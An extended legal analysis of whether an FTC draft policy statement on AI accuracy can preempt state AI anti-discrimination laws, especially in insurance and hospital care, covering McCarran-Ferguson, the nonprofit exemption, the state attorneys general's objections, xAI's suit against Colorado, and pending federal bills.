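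Suppose the life insurer advertises that it bases its prices only on risk, although its pricing model leaves out credit history to reduce a racial gap. An applicant might have a fair complaint about that advertisement, but her state's insurance commissioner would be the one to handle it.

Congress has since reinforced this division. A 1980 law bars the FTC from studying the insurance business unless one of the two congressional commerce committees asks it to. In January 2021, Congress made health insurers subject to federal antitrust law, including the part of Section 5 on unfair methods of competition, but it did not extend the FTC's power over deception.

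### What counts as the business of insurance

McCarran-Ferguson covers the business of insurance, which is less than everything an insurer does. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court asked three questions about a disputed practice:

- Does it spread or transfer policyholders' risk?
- Is it an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and the people it insures?
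- Does it involve only companies in the insurance industry?

The insurer in that case asked a committee of chiropractors whether treatments were necessary and the fees reasonable. The Court held that using the committee was not the business of insurance. The committee did by hand much of what utilization review software does now, so a health insurer's purchase of such software probably isn't the business of insurance either.

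A denial letter may count as part of the business of insurance. In *Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court described carrying out an insurance contract as an essential part of that business, and deciding whether to pay a claim is close to that. The FTC therefore has a stronger case for authority over a company that sells review software than over an insurer that misleads a patient about why it refused to pay.

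The FTC's authority over the data company that sells the life insurer its pricing model is less clear. The Supreme Court has said that setting rates is part of the business of insurance, and the company could argue that its model sets rates. But the company isn't an insurer, and its contract with the insurer doesn't transfer any policyholder's risk. A court would probably let the FTC proceed. The company's argument would be stronger in car and home insurance, where states directly supervise some of the organizations that supply insurers with rating data.

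### Hospitals and the nonprofit limit

Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations". The Act defines a corporation as an organization that carries on business for its own or its members' profit. A charitable hospital does not meet this definition, even if it takes in more money than it spends.

Courts look at how an organization operates as well as its charter. In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against nonprofit blood banks and hospitals in the Kansas City area because nobody profited from them. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the FTC pursue a nonprofit association because it brought substantial economic benefits to its members, mostly dentists in private practice. The FTC can therefore reach an organization that is nonprofit in name only, or a trade group that serves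 businesses, but not an ordinary charitable hospital.

The FTC Act's general exemption for nonprofits excludes most hospitals. In recent annual counts by the American Hospital Association, about 58% of US community hospitals were private nonprofits, about 24% were for-profit, and about 18% were run by state and local governments. The FTC's power over public hospitals is uncertain. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that a state acting as a sovereign isn't a "person" under the FTC Act, but a county that runs a hospital may not be acting as a sovereign.

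The nonprofit limit also protects some health insurers, including several Blue Cross plans. It doesn't protect mutual life insurers, which belong to their policyholders and operate for their benefit, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act does protect them.

### Who remains within reach

| Organization | Can the FTC bring a deception case? |
|---|---|
| Company that sells the hospital score | Yes, if it operates for profit, even if its customers don't |
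| Nonprofit hospital that uses the score | No |
| For-profit hospital that uses the score | Yes |
| Data company that sells the pricing model | Probably, because selling a model isn't itself insurance |
| Life insurer that uses the model | No, for pricing and advertising that state law regulates |
| For-profit health insurer that uses review software | Probably not for what it tells patients about coverage |
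| Maker of a consumer health chatbot | Yes, if it operates for profit |

The FTC has long acted against companies that sell health services to consumers online. In 2023 it ordered the counseling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. A company that offers a chatbot for medical questions also makes promises directly to the people who rely on its product, so the draft statement fits such a company best. But the state rules on discrimination in medical care and insurance hardly affect a chatbot that only answers questions, so they give its maker little reason to correct it.

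The state rules matter much more to the two companies in the running examples. The FTC can sue the vendor of the hospital score for misleading a hospital, even if the hospital is a nonprofit, because the hospital would be the victim. If the hospital then gives patients a leaflet with a false claim about the score, the FTC can act only if the hospital operates for profit. Otherwise the patients would have to rely on their state's attorney general or on state law.

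For life insurance, the FTC can probably sue the data company but not the insurer, which state commissioners regulate. Deception is less likely in the data company's sale to the insurer than in the insurer's sale to an applicant, because the insurer is a professional buyer that may well have asked for the correction, while the applicant knows almost nothing about the model.

### Obeying both laws

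The Constitution gives federal law priority over state law. Congress can displace a state law expressly, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. The FTC does not claim that Congress did either here. As Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains, the agency must therefore rely on conflict preemption, a form of implied preemption in which federal law overrides a conflicting state law even though no statute expressly displaces it.

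Courts recognize a conflict between state and federal law when a company can't obey both, or when it can obey both but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

The FTC argues in its draft statement that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5's purpose. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reads the draft as extending this argument to state laws that require companies to change their outputs. The first claim is sound, since a state can't order a company to commit fraud. The extension is harder to defend, because a company can change a model without deceiving people about it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

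Suppose a state rule requires the data company to remove credit history from its pricing model. The company could remove it and tell the insurer that it did so and that the new model predicts deaths slightly less well. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. If they do, the company can comply with both the state rule and Section 5, and the argument that it cannot obey both fails.

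Two Supreme Court cases about drug labels support this conclusion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient argued under state law that a brand-name drug's label should have carried a stronger warning. The Court rejected the manufacturer's claim that federal law made this impossible, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for federal permission. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the makers of a generic drug won because federal law required them to use the same label as the brand-name version. An AI company is like the brand-name manufacturer because it doesn't need anyone's permission to tell customers how it changed a model.

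The result would differ if a state forbade the warning, because a company that had to correct its model and keep quiet about it could not obey both laws. None of the state measures described above forbids it. Colorado's 2021 insurance statute keeps insurers' filings confidential, but that limits what the state may release, not what insurers may tell their customers. Colorado's draft rules on "accurate expectations" would rule out an exaggerated warning but not a true one. Even if a state banned the warning, a court would normally set aside only the ban and leave the duty to correct the model in place.

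Companies still can't be sure which wording would satisfy the FTC. Arnold & Porter asks whether they could simply say that a system's outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. If so, most companies could obey both laws by adding one prominent sentence. If the FTC rejected every workable wording, the two laws would be closer to conflicting, but the FTC would contradict its own statement that disclosure can work.

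The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) likewise concludes that companies can generally comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act. It also doubts that the FTC has a workable deception theory.

### The argument that state law is an obstacle

The FTC's better argument is that state anti-discrimination laws lead to hidden changes in AI models on a large scale. Hundreds of developers could face liability for gaps between groups, and each could respond by making many small adjustments to its models. Few customers would understand a full list of these changes, and patients and insurance applicants might never see one. The FTC can't investigate every model. It could therefore claim that the states are creating the kind of deception that Congress passed Section 5 to prevent, even if each company could in theory disclose everything.

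*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) gives this argument some support. A driver hurt in a crash sued Honda under local law because her car had no airbag. Federal safety rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraints. Honda could have obeyed both laws by installing airbags, but the Supreme Court ruled for the company because a duty to install them in every car would have defeated federal regulators' deliberate plan for a mix of restraints. A state therefore can't win just by showing that a company could have obeyed both laws.

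The comparison with *Geier* also exposes the argument's main weakness, because the regulators in that case had issued a binding rule with a specific plan. Section 5 contains no plan for how developers should build models, and a policy statement can't add one. The purpose of Section 5 is to stop deception, and a state can push a company to change its model without pushing it to hide the change. Some state rules require companies to report such changes to their customers.

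The FTC can also address hidden changes more simply, by suing the company that hid them. If the hospital vendor retrains its score under pressure from Colorado's liability rules and doesn't tell its customers, the FTC can bring a deception case over the silence without asking a court to remove the state's rule. Section 5 would then require the vendor to be honest, in addition to what the state requires.

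Recent decisions further weaken the argument. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. It held that federal law doesn't override a state law merely because the state law might upset federal enforcement priorities. Tech Policy Press adds that courts presume Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose is clear. This presumption is strongest in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and insurance. A court could still find that a future state law discouraging disclosure was an obstacle to federal law, but Colorado's act is unlikely to qualify.

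### What the attorneys general argue

On 31 July 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) sent the FTC a letter on behalf of a group of state attorneys general. The letter's opening names 21 jurisdictions, including Massachusetts and the District of Columbia, but it has only 20 signatures. Minnesota's is missing, which may be a clerical error, since the letter cites Minnesota's consumer protection statute among those of the participating states.

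The attorneys general make two main points about preemption. First, Congress put no preemption clause in Section 5, though it wrote one into the federal law on cigarette labels, which expressly bars states from adding certain rules on advertising. Second, they say that the FTC can't declare a state law preempted. Congress can displace state law by amending the federal statute, and courts can decide what the existing statute means.

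The second point is stronger. The attorneys general rely on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Federal Communications Commission had tried to override state rules on how telephone companies accounted for their equipment. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission, explaining that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power.

The FTC admits that Section 5 has no preemption clause, but it relies on implied preemption, which doesn't need one. The missing clause still suggests that Congress expected the FTC Act to operate alongside state law. The attorneys general say that states have passed laws against discrimination and other harmful practices since the FTC Act became law, and that none has created the impossible choice the FTC describes.

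Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF examine the only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan had required natural gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over interstate gas rates and facilities, along with tools for examining how pipelines raised money. Congress has not given the FTC comparable control over AI.

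The three groups find a closer parallel in a dispute over internet access. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published a policy statement setting out principles for how internet providers should behave. Three years later it relied on those principles to order changes at Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, saying that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The case didn't involve a state law, but if an agency can't bind a company with a policy statement, it probably can't bind a state with one either.

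The Justice Department took a similar view during Trump's first term. According to TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), the department promised not to issue guidance presented as binding on anyone outside the executive branch, including state governments.

### What a binding rule could do

The FTC could instead write a formal rule, which can preempt state law. In the 1980s, it used a rule to ban certain harsh debt collection terms that some states expressly allowed. Zweifel-Keegan notes that an appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited preemption to direct conflicts with state law. Courts have not let the FTC take over a whole area of law.

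In another appeals court decision, *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the court struck down a broader FTC rule that would have stopped states from enforcing several restrictions on optometrists. The FTC had concluded that the restrictions harmed consumers, but the court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency power over states acting as sovereigns. A rule that required AI companies to disclose changes to their models would stand a better chance than one that limited which discrimination laws states could enforce.

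Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that even a formal rule would fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power of vast economic and political importance. This argument is persuasive against a rule that sets a national standard for accurate AI and overrides every state law that departs from it. It is much less persuasive against a narrow disclosure rule, because the FTC has for decades regulated what sellers tell buyers.

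A rule on deceptive practices also takes far longer to issue than a policy statement. The FTC has to show that the practice is widespread, hold a hearing if someone asks for one, and defend its evidence in court. As of early December 2026, it had proposed only a policy statement.

### Extra protection for state insurance laws

McCarran-Ferguson also protects states regardless of whom the FTC can sue. Under the act, no federal statute can "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Section 5 is a general ban on deception, so a court can't read it to override such a law by implication, even if the court accepts the FTC's view that the law is an obstacle.

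The protection doesn't exempt everyone in the insurance market from federal law. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), policyholders sued a health insurer under a federal racketeering law, accusing it of secretly getting hospital discounts and not passing on their share. The Supreme Court allowed the case because the federal law didn't conflict with Nevada's insurance rules or frustrate the state's policy. By the same reasoning, the FTC could probably sue the data company for lying to an insurer about its model. The suit wouldn't interfere with Colorado's rules, which don't require the company to lie.

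The state measures differ in how much protection they get:

| Measure | Protection under McCarran-Ferguson |
|---|---|
| Colorado SB 21-169, on discrimination by insurers | Strong, because it regulates insurers' pricing and underwriting |
| New York's circular letter | Doubtful for the letter, which interprets law, but strong for the insurance statutes behind it |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 and similar laws on coverage decisions | Probably strong for the parts that regulate insurers |
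| Colorado SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Weak, because it covers seven fields and mostly exempts insurers |
| California's advice on AI in hospitals | None, because it doesn't rest on insurance law |

The entry on coverage decisions differs from what *Pireno* might suggest because courts read this part of the act more broadly. In *Pireno*, a review of medical necessity fell outside the business of insurance, but this part protects laws whose purpose is to regulate insurance. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court treated an Illinois law on independent review of coverage denials as insurance regulation. That case concerned a different federal statute, but the Court used similar tests.

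The FTC's argument is therefore weakest against the rules most likely to change a life insurer's prices. The FTC can still use the argument against Colorado's general AI act and rules for hospitals, but in both cases it has to win on ordinary conflict preemption.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The main court challenge to Colorado's AI law relies on constitutional claims, not on an argument that Section 5 displaces the law. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over the original 2024 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. xAI said the act would force developers to give up the objective pursuit of truth and promote the state's views.

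xAI also had to show that the act applied to it. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, the company told the court that people use Grok in important decisions. Mortgage brokers use it to speed up underwriting, for instance, and health care providers use it to draft discharge summaries and help review medical images.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The department argues that the act violated equal protection because companies that had to watch for gaps between groups would adjust their systems by race and sex until the gaps disappeared. The act also exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical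 discrimination", and xAI said this exemption wrote discrimination into law.

The Justice Department's case against Colorado's AI act overlaps with the FTC's theory. The department told the court that the act distorts the outputs of AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). But a ruling that the act is unconstitutional would not establish that changing a model deceives its users. The ruling would also bind only the parties at first. If xAI won and the federal appeals court for the region agreed, federal courts in Colorado and five neighboring states would have to follow the appeals court's decision.

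The case has barely moved since April because Colorado replaced the act. On 27 April the court suspended the proceedings and set this sequence:

1. The attorney general adopts final rules for the new act.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop enforcement, and changes its complaint if necessary.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. Fourteen days after the ruling, the ban on enforcement ends for any later violations.

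The order permanently bars the attorney general from acting on earlier violations. If the court ruled on 1 April 2027, for example, the attorney general could act only on violations after 15 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says the state promised not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI and seems to cover every company.

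The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for the rules. If the office meets that deadline, xAI's request will be due by late January 2027. In his comments on the interim draft, Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the act takes effect on 1 January.

The new act weakens both plaintiffs' cases because Colorado repealed the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity that they attacked. The Justice Department could still argue that liability for discrimination pushes companies to adjust models by race, but that argument would also count against the older civil rights laws on which the liability depends. xAI may also find it harder to show that the act covers Grok, since the new definition excludes some general-purpose chatbots.

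As of 16 November, the only new entry on the court's docket since April concerned a lawyer leaving the case. Jena Griswold won the November election for attorney general, as reported in Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and will replace Weiser as attorney general and defendant in January.

A constitutional challenge could reach state insurance laws that the FTC's theory can't, because McCarran-Ferguson limits only the effect of federal statutes. An insurer or data company could challenge Colorado's 2021 insurance statute on free speech or equal protection grounds. A Commerce Clause claim would have little chance, because the Supreme Court has long held that Congress used McCarran-Ferguson to free state insurance regulation from that clause's limits.

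If Colorado sued the data company for discrimination, the company could also test the FTC's theory by arguing in its defense that Section 5 displaces the state's law. The judge could consider the FTC's policy statement but would have to interpret Section 5 independently. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

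### Bills in Congress

Congress could displace state AI laws by statute, but had not done so by early December 2026. In his December 2025 order, Trump asked for a legislative proposal as well as the FTC's policy statement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF take the request for legislation as a sign that the order's drafters knew a policy statement couldn't substitute for a law. The order listed some subjects to leave out of the proposal, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but did not list health care or insurance.

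Members of both parties opposed the failed attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws. EPIC (2026) cites letters of opposition from 17 Republican governors, 36 attorneys general and about 300 state policymakers.

In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced a bill that would suspend many state AI laws for five years. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading bill of late 2026, wants that bill to spare state laws that are more protective. Under that approach, Colorado could probably keep its anti-discrimination rules.

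Neither bill had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

Under McCarran-Ferguson, Congress can override state insurance laws only with a statute that specifically relates to insurance. A new bill that banned state AI laws in general terms could therefore displace Colorado's SB 26-189 for the hospital vendor but leave SB 21-169 in force for the life insurer.
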